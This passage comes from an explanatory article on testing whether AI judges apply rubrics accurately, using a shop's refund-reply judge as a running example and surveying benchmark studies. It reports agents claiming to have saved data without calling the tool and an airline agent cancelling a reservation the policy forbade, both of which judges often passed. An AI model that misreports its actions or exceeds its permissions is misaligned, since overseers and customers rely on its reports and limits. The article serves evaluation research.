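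One remedy is to add an option such as "maybe" and tell raters exactly when to use it. The refund judge's "not applicable" option serves a similar purpose. But people may disagree about toxicity on principle, and better drafting won't resolve that disagreement. Then the specification can require the judge to defer, or record that both verdicts are acceptable so that the checker doesn't count either as an error.

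### Criteria that change as people read outputs

The shop did not foresee the address question when it wrote its deadline criterion, and few people who write criteria foresee every case. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes EvalGen, a tool that helps people write criteria, asks them to grade some outputs, and selects automatic graders that match their grades. In a qualitative study, users needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them define the criteria. The paper's term for this is criteria drift, which, unlike judge drift, is a change in the standard itself. Some criteria seemed to depend on the outputs users had seen, which makes it hard to settle criteria in advance.

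The difficulty is manageable if the shop locks each version of its criteria instead of trying to write a final version at the start. It can draft the criteria using a pilot sample, then lock that version before the judge starts issuing verdicts. When a new kind of reply exposes a gap, the owner approves a new version and the judge regrades past replies under it, since even a small edit can shift verdicts elsewhere. Each verdict carries the version number of the criteria used, so a checker can test it against the criteria in force at the time.

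Hong and colleagues' system, RULERS, locks the criteria a judge uses. A language model turns a human rubric into a checklist, with a description of each score and rules for evidence. The model might produce a different checklist on another run, so the system saves one version and computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The judge uses that version for every text in the task and marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present. A statistical model fitted to 200 human-scored examples then converts these marks to the human scale. The specification should also include this conversion, because it affects the score.

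With GPT-4o judging a set of student essays, RULERS reached a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.71 with human scores. This measure of agreement penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Asking GPT-4o for a score directly gave 0.44, and the best of three other methods gave 0.49. Those methods lacked the final conversion, but Hong and colleagues report that further tests showed it was not the only cause of the improvement. RULERS was not the best method for judging summaries with Llama models, and all the judges are old by current standards. If the model mistranslates the human rubric, every verdict based on the locked checklist will repeat the error, so the owner should compare the checklist with the original before locking it.

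### Tying a score to evidence

RULERS also requires the judge to cite evidence from the text it is grading, and a program checks each citation against the rule for that type of criterion. Under a similar rule, the refund judge could pass a reply on the deadline criterion only if it quoted the sentence that states the deadline and the relevant line of the policy. A program could then confirm that both quotations are genuine. The criterion on forbidden promises needs a different rule, because a reply passes when it contains no such promise, which leaves nothing to quote. The shop could require the judge to list every promise in the reply, and the checker could compare that list with the text.

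For AI agents, the evidence is often in the record of their actions. In *Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, 2026), experts write the scoring guidelines and audit rules before testing starts, and the rules link each score to specific turns and tool calls. Software can apply some of these rules without a judge's opinion, for example by checking whether a tool call the agent claims to have made appears in the record. Across 23,500 turns in finance, healthcare and coding tests, some agents claimed to have saved or updated information without calling the necessary tool. Bousetouane is affiliated with the company behind the testing tool, so his claims about the overall method need independent testing, but anyone with the records can verify a missing call.

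The specification can set the same kind of rule for an agent judge, such as requiring it to query the payments database before it passes any draft that reports a refund. A pass without that query breaks the specification even if the refund exists.

### Rubrics that models write

Since people revise their criteria anyway, a team might let the judge write them. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) tested this with five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, on four datasets of dialogue, summaries and instruction-following. The models typically wrote five to eight criteria per dataset, most of them readable and relevant. Between 20% and 100% of the distinct criteria matched one written by people, depending on the model, the dataset and the prompt.

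Each model then scored outputs under its own criteria, once with worked examples and once without. Siro and colleagues say the two rounds typically agreed 70% to 90% of the time, but only half of their 20 figures fall in that range, and the full set runs from 41% to 92%. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest agreement and GPT-4o the highest, both on summaries of biomedical papers. Agreement between different models was limited. The models also had trouble with human-written criteria that depended on facts. Their scores correlated with human scores at about 0.8 to 0.9 on the dialogue and instruction-following data, but at less than 0.3 on the biomedical summaries.

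Newer models may draft better criteria, but they still can't draw on information they don't have. A model could easily suggest clarity and politeness as criteria for refund replies, but unless someone supplied the shop's policy, it would not know that the shop doesn't refund postage. A model's draft can save the shop time and suggest criteria it had overlooked, but the draft becomes a declared standard only when the owner has corrected it, adopted it and settled its final wording before the judge starts work.

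## How accurately do judges apply individual criteria?

Once the shop has locked its specification, it can test how well the judge follows that specification. It draws a sample of the kind of replies the judge will mark in use, and people who know the refund policy mark each reply on each criterion without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge then marks the same replies. For each criterion, the shop counts the replies that broke it but were passed by the judge (wrong passes) and those that met it but were failed (wrong fails).

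Suppose the sample is 200 replies that all discuss refunds, which makes 600 verdicts on the three criteria.

| Criterion | Replies that met it | Wrong fails | Replies that broke it | Wrong passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct deadline | 170 | 3 | 30 | 4 |
| No forbidden promise | 180 | 1 | 20 | 14 |
| Answers the question | 160 | 12 | 40 | 2 |

The judge agrees with the people on 564 of the 600 verdicts (94%), but it passes 14 of the 20 replies that make a forbidden promise. A wrong pass may commit the shop to paying someone's postage, while a wrong fail only sends a good draft to a member of staff.

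### Reports, coding records and single criteria

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models this way. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 cases, each pairing an AI agent's output with one yes/no criterion. In 1,615 cases the output is a research report, averaging about 7,100 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the other 843 it is the record of a coding agent's work, including failed attempts and repairs, and averages 49,400 tokens. The researchers first removed criteria that nobody could settle from the material, such as one that asked for the "most up-to-date" information without giving a date. Hired annotators and an internal group then labelled every case separately, which took about 500 hours. The two groups agreed on 90.4% of cases, with a kappa of 0.81, and the researchers settled the rest by rechecking the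 evidence.

The paper gives a condensed example of a judge misapplying a criterion. An assistant had hidden instructions not to reveal secret keys and not to mention that rule. When a user asked for a key, the assistant refused, but cited the rule as its reason. The criterion was that the assistant must not quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions. The judge passed the response because the assistant had kept the key secret, which the criterion did not cover.

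The scores below are balanced accuracy, which gives met and broken criteria equal weight.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding records | Weakest category in coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 | Requested task, 86.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 | Planning, 83.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 | Tool use, 81.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 | Planning, 81.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9 | 77.1 | Tool use, 73.6 |
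| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 74.0 | Tool use, 64.7 |

The best judges did about as well as the human annotators, who averaged 94.5 on reports and 90.5 on coding records when compared with the final labels. The human scores are somewhat inflated because the annotators' own labels went into the final ones. These results suggest that the strongest AI judges can apply a clear criterion well.

The judges' scores for each category are rough because the coding agents failed only 145 of the 843 criteria, and those failures are spread over four categories. If tool-use criteria failed at the average rate, that category would contain about 16 failures, and each would move a judge's score by three points.

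The researchers read the leading models' errors and found two common kinds. Judges accepted partial evidence as if it satisfied the whole criterion, or they added a requirement, such as particular wording, that the criterion didn't contain. The leading models mostly erred on different cases. Among GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, the average overlap in errors was 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding records. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding records, where it treated optional steps as compulsory, but more lenient on reports. Claude Opus 4.7 showed the opposite pattern. A judge's errors on one kind of work may therefore not predict its errors on another.

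### Disputed cases and long checklists

Harder cases produce much lower scores. In *RUBRICEVAL*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges can tell if a response meets one requirement of its instructions. They first had four model judges mark whole checklists, and discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The four then marked each remaining criterion again, giving reasons. If they now agreed, the case went into an easy set of 2,034. If they still disagreed, two other models read the reasons and decided, and the cases on which those two agreed formed a hard set of 1,452.

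GPT-4o, a common judge in such benchmarks, had a balanced accuracy of 84.4% on the easy set and 56.0% on the hard one, where guessing gives 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7% on the hard set. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 3 Pro scored highest on that set, with 84.8% and 83.0%.

These figures are weak evidence about routine verdicts, because the researchers had removed the cases on which every judge agreed. The labels are also less reliable than RuVerBench's. Models produced them, o3 was one of the two models that decided the hard cases, and people who checked a sample of 160 agreed with 85.0%. If about 15% of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge would score only around 85%, so the benchmark can't be used to measure how far o3 and Gemini are from perfect. The results do show that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were unreliable on criteria where other judges disagreed with each other.

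The study also compared marking one criterion per call with marking a whole checklist at once. GPT-4.1, which gave reasons in both cases, scored 82.2% with separate calls and 70.4% with the checklist. Part of this gap may come from the labels, since the judges that produced them had also looked at disputed criteria individually. But Peng and colleagues found a similar effect with human labels. On coding records, every model they tested lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points. On research reports, the changes were small and included both gains and losses. The refund judge has only three criteria and short replies to mark, so it may not need separate calls, but the shop can find out by running its test both ways.

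Asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict also helped. Most of the gain came from the first three to five votes, because voting removes random variation but not the errors a judge makes every time.

### Where the reference marks come from

Expert approval of a rubric does not show that a judge applies it accurately, though it is sometimes offered as evidence of this. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), a model extracted research goals from published papers and wrote criteria for grading plans to achieve them. Machine-learning experts approved 84% of the criteria they checked. That supports the criteria, but it does not measure how often the judge misapplied them during training. The judge was a frozen copy of the model being trained.

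The scoring rule in that study was also stricter than the criteria. For each criterion, the judge listed which of seven general guidelines the relevant part of the plan violated, and the criterion counted as met only if the list was empty. One guideline concerned cost, so a plan could contain the feature a criterion required and still lose the mark because the judge thought it too expensive. Experts who labelled plans by the criterion's wording alone would count such fails as errors, even if the judge had followed its instructions. Labellers therefore need the scoring rule as well as the criteria.

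The experts preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of the goals, which suggests that the judge's scores were useful for training. Goel and colleagues needed the scores only for that purpose, whereas a judge at a release gate has to be right about each individual reply.

In some tasks a program can supply the reference marks. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,808 generated tasks in which an agent must call software tools, each with a known solution. Six judges scored the agents' plans 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four criteria: choosing the right tools, supplying the right inputs, using the right order, and covering the whole request. A program scored the same criteria by comparing each plan with the solution. Alignment is 1 minus the absolute difference between the judge's score and the program's, so a judge that gives 1 where the program gives 0.5 has an alignment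 of 0.5.

On the hardest requests, with the solution withheld from the judges, the paper reports that all six scored between 77% and 82%, and it describes this as a ceiling that larger models do not raise. The full results range from 69% to 85%, depending mainly on which model wrote the plans. For plans by any one model, the six judges scored within 4.3 points of each other.

Task difficulty and the prompt, which made full marks the default, may each explain part of this. A judge that gave every plan full marks would have an alignment equal to the plans' average score, whatever its ability. When Verma and colleagues changed the default to 0.5, average alignment rose by 4.1 and 5.6 points on plans from the two weakest models, and by at most one point on plans from the others. The judges' alignment should be compared with the alignment from always giving full marks, to show how much the judges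 contribute.

Agreement with a program is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. The program scores the order of steps by position. If the solution is to look up the purchase, check the policy and issue the refund, and the agent skips only the look-up, neither remaining step is in its expected position. The program then gives 0, while a judge might reasonably give 0.5. A human annotator who checked 120 records agreed with the program on 92.7% of scores overall but only 82.5% of scores for inputs, where the program penalised harmless extras.

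### The cancelled reservation

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison so far between judges and other ways of checking an agent. It introduces the comparison with a case in which a customer asks an airline's AI agent to cancel a reservation that the policy doesn't allow it to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, the conversation ends politely, and the judge passes it. The case comes from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline or a shop. The agents have a written policy and a database they can change. Im ran 90 tasks repeatedly with two agent models and four sets of safeguards, which produced 2,160 conversations.

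Four evaluators graded all of them. The first, the benchmark's own scoring program, compared the final database and the agent's required actions with the correct ones. The second was a GPT-4.1-mini judge that read the transcript, and the third was the same judge given the policy document as well. The fourth, a simple program called the boundary evaluator, checked whether the task required a database change and whether one had happened.

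When the judge graded a conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's program on only 56.2% of conversations. Norman and colleagues and Tiwari had also found that other judges gave repeatable but inaccurate verdicts. In almost every disagreement here, the program failed the conversation and the judge passed it. This happened with 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the program failed.

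To find out which was right, two people labelled 120 conversations without seeing any evaluator's verdict. They judged whether the agent handled the task correctly, whether it complied with the policy, and whether it was right to change the data or leave it alone. Im weighted the results to represent all 2,160 conversations and also ran stronger judges, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on the 120.

Im reports wrong passes as a share of all conversations, which is 40% for the first judge. The table shows them as a share of only the conversations in which people found the task mishandled (43% of the total), which is 92%.

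| Evaluator | Agreement on task | Mishandled tasks passed | Correct tasks failed | Agreement on policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers yes | 57% | 100% | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58% | 92% | 3% | 67% |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 62% | 88% | 0% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 30% | 23% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58% | 0% | 74% | 46% |
| Boundary evaluator | 77% | 50% | 3% | 60% |
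| Benchmark's program | 82% | 16% | 20% | 65% |

GPT-4.1-mini barely differed from a judge that passes everything. Sol was much better, but when given the policy, it failed most of the correct work as well as all of the bad work. Sol with the policy looks the same as GPT-4.1-mini without it if you measure only agreement, even though they make opposite errors.

In 11 of the labelled conversations, the agent had made a change it should have refused. GPT-4.1-mini passed all 11. With full transcripts instead of shortened ones, it still passed 10, and Sol without the policy passed 6. The boundary evaluator caught all 11, but this was nearly guaranteed, because it checks for unexpected changes to the database and Im selected the cases partly by that criterion. A fairer test is the 53 conversations in which people thought the decision about the data was wrong for any reason. The boundary evaluator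 caught 24 of these, Sol without the policy 34, and the benchmark's program 40. In most of the cases the boundary evaluator missed, the task did call for a change, but the agent got its content or timing wrong.

On policy compliance, always answering "compliant" would have matched the human labels 68.8% of the time, more often than any of the four evaluators, which matched them between 59.5% and 67.2% of the time. Because most conversations complied, an evaluator could catch some violations and still score below 68.8%, so these results don't show that judges cannot detect violations. The differences were also well within the margin of error. The labels were not very reliable either. The two annotators agreed on 65% of conversations at first and 74% after meeting to settle what compliance meant, with a kappa of only 0.31.

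The evaluators also gave no separate verdict on policy. Each passed or failed the conversation as a whole, and Im compared that verdict with the labels for all three questions. The result is therefore strong evidence against reporting an overall pass as proof of compliance, but weak evidence about a judge asked about policy separately. Im proposes splitting the policy into clauses that a checker can test against specific events in the record, which is close to what the refund shop did with its criteria.

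The study also shows how missing evidence can produce wrong fails. In some runs, a GPT-4.1-mini verifier checked each proposed database change against the policy before the agent made it. These checks did not significantly reduce forbidden changes, and they stopped legitimate ones in the two retail conversations that Im traced. In one, the verifier rejected a valid order change five times, mostly because it found no confirmation of the order's status. The status was at character 950 of a database result, but the software passed the verifier only the first 800 characters. Anyone who finds many wrong fails should check what the judge received before changing the criteria or the model.

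### Planting known faults

Bad replies are often too rare for a random sample to contain many, so the shop can make its own. It takes replies that staff have approved and plants one fault in each, for example by changing 30 days to 14, adding an offer to refund the postage, or deleting the sentence that answers the question. The edit determines the correct verdict, so the shop only has to check that the edit worked. If it plants 50 faults of each kind and the judge passes 4 of the replies with wrong deadlines and 30 of those with postage offers, the shop knows that the judge is neglecting the criterion the postage offers violate.

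The judge should also grade the unedited originals, mixed in with the faulty ones. Without them, a judge as severe as Sol with the policy would look perfect.

Planted faults can be easier to spot than real ones. An offer to refund postage, pasted into a finished reply, may stand out more than a chatbot's own vague wording, such as "we'll make sure you're not out of pocket". For this reason, Pan, Lin and colleagues used unedited model responses instead of artificial failures. A low rate of wrong passes on planted faults therefore doesn't guarantee the same rate on natural ones, though a high rate is already a reason for concern. The shop can make the test harder by basing its edits on mistakes its chatbot has made.

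A checker can also plant a fault in the material given to the judge, as Verma and colleagues did when they replaced the reference solution with one from a different task. With the wrong solution, QwQ-32B, an open model, scored about as well as it did with no reference. Gemini 2.5 Pro's alignment on the hard tasks was 78.9% with either the wrong or the right solution, against 84.6% with none. These figures fit better with a judge that became harsher when any reference was present and made little use of its content than with one that anchors on whatever reference it sees, which the researchers take the result to prove. A judge that followed a solution to a different task would have marked nearly every correct plan as wrong, and its alignment should have collapsed. On either reading, tests with only correct references would not have revealed the weakness.

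### Correcting a reported pass rate

If the shop knows how often its judge errs, it can estimate the true pass rate from the reported one. Let p be the share of replies that are really good, a the share of good replies that the judge passes, and b the share of bad replies that it fails. The judge's reported pass rate q combines the good replies it passes with the bad ones it lets through:

q = a·p + (1 − b)·(1 − p)

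Solving for p gives:

p = (q + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

Suppose a judge passes 90% of good replies, fails 80% of bad ones, and passes 76% of all replies. The corrected rate, or the share of replies that are actually good, is (0.76 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.56 / 0.70 = 80%. Out of 1,000 replies, 800 would then be good and 200 bad. The judge would pass 720 of the good ones and 40 of the bad ones, which makes 760, or 76%.

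The correction adjusts the total but not the individual verdicts, so the 40 bad replies still reach customers and the 80 good replies that the judge failed are still held back.

The correction also requires a judge that can distinguish good replies from bad ones. The denominator, a + b − 1, is zero for a judge that passes both equally often, and when it is close to zero, small errors in q produce very large errors in p. The GPT-4.1-mini judge in Im's study passed about 97% of correct tasks and failed about 8% of mishandled ones, so its denominator is roughly 0.04. An error of one point in its reported pass rate would move the corrected rate by more than 20 points. The same error moves the refund judge's corrected rate by 1.4 points.

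The error rates must also hold for the replies the formula is applied to. If the shop measures them on one chatbot and then switches to another whose mistakes are subtler, b will fall and the formula will give a wrong answer without any warning. The shop therefore has to measure the error rates again whenever the chatbot or the judge changes.

### How many labels are enough

An error rate estimated from a sample is uncertain. For an error rate e measured on n independent labels, the 95% margin of error is approximately 1.96 × √(e(1 − e)/n). At an error rate of 10%, the margin is about 6 percentage points either way with 100 labels and about 3 with 400, because halving the margin takes four times as many labels.

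The n in this formula is the number of cases in which the error could occur, so for wrong passes it counts only the bad replies. If one reply in ten is bad, a random sample of 400 has about 40 bad replies, and a judge that fails 80% of them could have a true rate of failing bad replies between about 68% and 92%. The corrected pass rate would range from 76% to 83% as a result, with the other figures unchanged.

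Very small counts need an exact method, and the ranges can be wide. GPT-4.1-mini wrongly passed 11 out of 11, but its true rate could be as low as 72%. Sol wrongly passed 6 out of 11, and its true rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 83%. These ranges are, if anything, too narrow, because the calculation assumes the conversations are independent. Im's 2,160 conversations include 24 attempts at each task, and attempts at the same task tend to go wrong in the same way. Similarly, the shop would learn much less from a hundred replies to one customer's question than from one reply to each of a hundred customers.

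The most efficient way to narrow the range is usually to label more of the replies that are likely to be bad, such as those that drew complaints or that two judges disagreed about. Im chose the 120 labelled conversations partly because judges had disagreed about them. A sample like this overstates how common bad replies are, so the checker has to record how likely each reply was to be chosen and weight the results accordingly for the error rates and corrected pass rate to describe the replies that customers receive.

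## Do a judge's verdicts depend on the criteria it cites?

A judge can reach the right verdicts without using its criteria if it relies on something that happens to correlate with them. Suppose 20 of the chatbot's 100 replies about refunds give a wrong deadline, and 18 of those 20 are clumsily written, compared with 4 of the 80 correct replies. A judge that ignores deadlines and fails every clumsy reply will fail 18 of the 20 wrong replies and pass 76 of the 80 correct ones. It agrees with the human labels on 94% of the replies, and its balanced accuracy is 92.5%. Measuring its error rates on each criterion would not reveal the fault. The shop would discover it only after switching to a chatbot that writes every reply well, when the judge would start passing nearly all the replies with wrong deadlines.

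A behavioural test, like the earlier one that made a curt reply friendlier, can find the fault sooner. The checker changes one thing and sees whether the verdict changes as the specification requires. This is a counterfactual test, because it shows what the verdict would have been if only that thing had been different.

### One pair for the refund judge

Suppose a reply gives a customer 30 days from delivery to return a jacket. The policy allows 30 days, and the judge passes the reply. The checker then changes the policy in the judge's evidence to 14 days and leaves the reply unchanged. The deadline in the reply is now wrong, so the verdict should change to a fail. If the judge still passes the reply, it isn't comparing the reply with the policy. It may be passing the reply because 30 days is a common refund period, or because the reply is polite.

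Changing the policy is a stricter test than planting a wrong deadline in the reply, because the reply stays the same word for word and its style can't explain a difference in the verdict. A full set of tests would also include changes that shouldn't affect the verdict.

| What the checker changes | What stays the same | Expected verdict on the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The policy, from 30 days to 14 | Reply and criterion | Pass becomes fail |
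| The reply's deadline, from 30 days to 14 | Policy and criterion | Pass becomes fail |
| The reply's tone, from curt to friendly | Deadline, policy and criterion | No change |
| The wording of the criterion, but not its meaning | Reply and policy | No change |

The checker should score pairs as well as single verdicts. On pairs where a pass should become a fail, a judge that passes everything gets half the verdicts right but no pairs right. The checker should also run the unchanged version twice, since some judges change their verdicts on identical input. If the judge reverses 5% of its verdicts on a repeat and 6% after the checker makes the tone friendlier, the tone probably has little effect.

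### Changes that should move the verdict

If judges relied on their instructions, better instructions should bring their scores closer to those of people following the same instructions. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving several models prompts with increasingly detailed descriptions of the quality they had to judge. The extra detail improved agreement with human scores only slightly. Perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a model, uses no instructions, yet it sometimes matched human scores better than the prompted judges did, especially on the quality of the writing.

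The models were of the GPT-4 and Llama 3 generation. One innocent explanation for the result may be that they had already learned what people mean by a coherent text, so a longer definition added nothing. That would not help with a criterion a model can't infer, such as the shop's rule against refunding postage. Testing whether a judge uses such a criterion requires changing the reply or the criterion itself.

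Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) did both in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, after an odd preliminary finding. They had a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, judge whether other models' responses met the criteria in HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians. They then trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the text of the criterion, without seeing the response. Its balanced accuracy on criteria held back from training was between 80% and 88%.

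This doesn't yet show that the judge ignored the responses, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. If most models leave out the exact dose of a drug, responses will usually fail a criterion that requires one, and even a perfect judge's verdicts would be predictable. Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran two counterfactual experiments.

In the first, they took 500 conversations with one criterion each. Another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote two responses for each conversation, one meant to satisfy the criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge graded both, which gave 493 usable pairs.

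| Verdicts on the pair | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the good response, failed the bad one | 186 | 37.7% |
| Passed both | 107 | 21.7% |
| Failed both | 112 | 22.7% |
| Failed the good response, passed the bad one | 88 | 17.8% |

The verdict therefore reversed as expected in only 37.7% of pairs. Adding up the rows shows that the judge passed 59% of the responses meant to satisfy the criterion and 40% of those meant to violate it. A judge that ignored the responses would have passed both kinds equally often, so this one used them, but only a little.

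The 88 pairs in the last row are suspicious, because a judge that relied only on a general impression would give both responses the same verdict and would not often prefer the one that broke the criterion. Some of these pairs may be noise. The researchers ran their models at a temperature of 1.0, which makes output vary, and did not measure how often the judge changed its verdict when given the same input again. In other pairs, Mistral-7B may have failed to write the response it was asked for. The researchers inspected the pairs by hand but do not report how many were faulty.

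In the second experiment, the response stayed the same and Mistral-7B reversed the criterion. The judge changed its verdict as expected for 16.8% of responses written by Gemma and 32.2% of those written by Llama, which looks even worse than the first experiment's result. In nearly all the failures, the judge decided that the response met neither the original criterion nor its reverse. This happened for 82.4% of all Gemma responses and 64.7% of all Llama responses.

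Such verdicts can be correct if the two criteria are not exact opposites. Suppose the shop's criterion is "states the correct refund deadline" and someone reverses it to "states a wrong refund deadline". A reply that mentions no deadline meets neither criterion, so a judge is right to fail it both times. The exact opposite would be "does not state the correct refund deadline", which is true whenever the original is false. It is hard to say how much of the result comes from judge error without knowing how many of the reversed criteria were exact opposites. The first experiment is better evidence, though it too concerns one small model.

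### Following a criterion in close cases

A more careful design lets only the criterion settle the verdict. In *When Accuracy Hides Path Dependence*, Uyar wrote pairs of two-sentence biographies of the same person. Both biographies were true and gave the same occupation, but each added a different fact. In one pair, one biography said that a writer had worked on happiness, and the other said that she had worked on management. The rubric gave one of these facts more weight, which determined which biography should win. Uyar then reworded the rubric twice without changing its meaning, and wrote a fourth version that swapped the weights so that the other biography should win. The judge saw every version with the biographies in both orders, and its verdict was the choice with the higher combined probability.

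| Result on 600 sets of rubrics | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the original rubric | 78.3% | 72.7% |
| Right on all four versions | 49.8% | 21.7% |
| Of those right on the original, also right after the weights were swapped | 74.0% | 42.9% |
| Of those right on the original, also right on both rewordings | 89.6% | 77.5% |

The drop between the first two rows overstates the problem, because a judge has four chances to go wrong in the second row and only one in the first. The third row is more informative. When Llama picked the right biography under the original rubric, it picked the right one after the swap only 42.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. It often kept its first choice even though the rubric now favoured the other biography.

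The judges did much better when the criterion left little room for doubt. In another test, they had to choose the answer that matched an answer key, and Uyar sometimes replaced the correct key with a wrong one. Both models followed all four versions of the key in at least 97% of cases. In one of the exceptions, the key gave the Eastern Caribbean dollar as the currency of São Tomé and Príncipe, but Qwen kept choosing the dobra, the real currency.

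Telling the judge more firmly to follow the criterion helped Qwen but hurt Llama. With the stricter prompt, Qwen got all four versions of the biography rubric right in 67.0% of cases, up from 49.8%. Llama fell from 21.7% to 13.2% and chose whichever biography came first 99.4% of the time. Even under the ordinary prompt, in most of the failures that Uyar inspected by hand, the judge's choice changed with the order of the biographies. A judge can therefore fail to follow a criterion without favoring the content of either answer.

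Uyar, an independent researcher, published the paper on a personal website, with no sign of peer review. The paper tests two small open models on artificial tasks. Its results therefore deserve less weight than its method, which others could reuse to check a judge whose verdicts have real consequences.

### Changes that should leave the verdict alone

A judge that follows a rubric should give the same score when the rubric changes only in form. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* by keeping the criteria the same but reversing the scale, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant very poor. To compare the two sets of scores, they converted the reversed scores to the normal scale by subtracting each from 6, or from 11 on a ten-point scale.

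Each judge scored every item three times: once with the normal rubric, once with the reversed rubric, and once more with the normal rubric. The third run measures ordinary retest noise. If A_floor is the share of items that got the same score in both normal runs, and A_flip is the share that got the same score in the first normal run and the converted reversed run, then the effect of the reversal is

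Δ = A_floor − A_flip

Suppose a judge gives 75% of items the same score after the reversal. If it repeats its scores 98% of the time without the reversal, the reversal accounts for a drop of 23 percentage points. If it repeats them only 75% of the time, the reversal has made no measurable difference.

The researchers tested seven judges on five benchmarks, at temperature 0 to keep variation low. These are the results for six of the judges on SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries scored for coherence, consistency with the source, and relevance.

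| Judge | Same score on a plain repeat | Same score after reversal | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 77.9% | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79.6% | 75.5% | 4.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.2% | 70.5% | 7.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 24.9 |

The drop for the seventh judge, Qwen3.5-122B, was between those of Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-4o-mini. Some figures in the last column differ slightly from the subtraction because of rounding.

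Gemma and GPT-5.4 both gave the same score after reversal about 81% of the time, so without the third run they would have looked about equally robust. But Gemma almost always repeated its scores under the normal rubric, so the reversal must have caused most of its changes. GPT-5.4 repeated its scores less often under the normal rubric. A small drop is also not a sufficient reason to choose a judge. Qwen3.5-27B had the smallest drop on SummEval but changed its score on nearly a fifth of the items when nothing had changed.

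The drop was above zero in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and above two points in 30. The largest was Gemma's 33.3 points on MT-bench, where the scale runs from 1 to 10. Finer scales make exact agreement harder, so drops on different benchmarks aren't comparable. The measure also counts a move from 4 to 5 the same as a move from 1 to 5. Even so, the changes were large enough to affect some rankings. On BiGGen-Bench, another of the five benchmarks, reversing the scale changed the top-ranked system for two of the seven judges.

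The size of the drop varied by criterion. For six of the seven judges on SummEval, it was smallest on consistency, which a judge can check by comparing the summary with its source. It was larger on coherence and relevance, which call for an overall impression. If this pattern is general, the refund judge's deadline criterion should be less affected than a criterion about helpfulness. But GPT-5.4 had its largest drop on consistency, and safety was among the most affected qualities on BiGGen-Bench despite having fairly explicit criteria. Kim and colleagues therefore offer only as a hypothesis that explicit, checkable criteria are less affected.

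The test doesn't show why a score changes. A judge may tend to give good work high numbers, or it may lose track of an unfamiliar scale halfway through. To examine the second possibility, the researchers checked whether GPT-4o-mini was more erratic on the reversed scale. It repeated 86.6% of its reversed scores and 90.2% of its normal ones, but its scores on the two scales agreed only 65.0% of the time. Extra noise on the reversed scale therefore explains little of the gap.

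### Averaging the two directions

As a remedy, Kim and colleagues propose scoring everything in both directions and averaging the results. This raised agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 combinations of judge and benchmark, usually by a small amount. On the three benchmarks where the judge had to pick the better of two responses, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 combinations.

Averaging two scores often helps because some of the random errors cancel, so the fair comparison for a mixed average of one normal and one reversed run is the average of two runs in the same direction. The researchers tested this for the four open models on all five benchmarks. The mixed average did not clearly beat both same-direction averages in any of the 20 cases. For Gemma on RewardBench, for example, it was 2.84 percentage points more accurate than two normal runs but only 0.19 points more accurate than two reversed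 runs. Much of the apparent benefit there came from the reversed scale, which happened to suit this judge.

Averaging also can't make a judge follow its rubric. In the extreme case, a judge ignores the reversal and gives an item the same score, s, under both rubrics. The converted reversed score is 6 − s, so the average is (s + 6 − s) / 2 = 3 for every item. This removes the effect of the scale's direction, but also all information about quality. The reversal is more useful as a test for choosing between judges than as a repair, especially since averaging requires judging each item twice. Kim and colleagues did not test pass/fail verdicts, so it remains unknown how much the problem affects a judge like the shop's.

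### Reasons that leave out the cause

Most judges can explain their verdicts, but an explanation can replace tests only if it mentions what affected the verdict. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) checked whether explanations mention something known to have changed the verdict. The researchers gave judges pairs of answers and attached an invented label to each answer, such as a statement that it was written in 2025 or in 1950. The judge picked the better answer and gave a short reason. The researchers then swapped the labels, left the answers unchanged, and asked again.

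They report a verdict shift rate, which is meant to be the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped, and a cue acknowledgment rate, which is the share of explanations that mention the label. A judge with a high shift rate and a low acknowledgment rate is using the label without mentioning it in its explanations.

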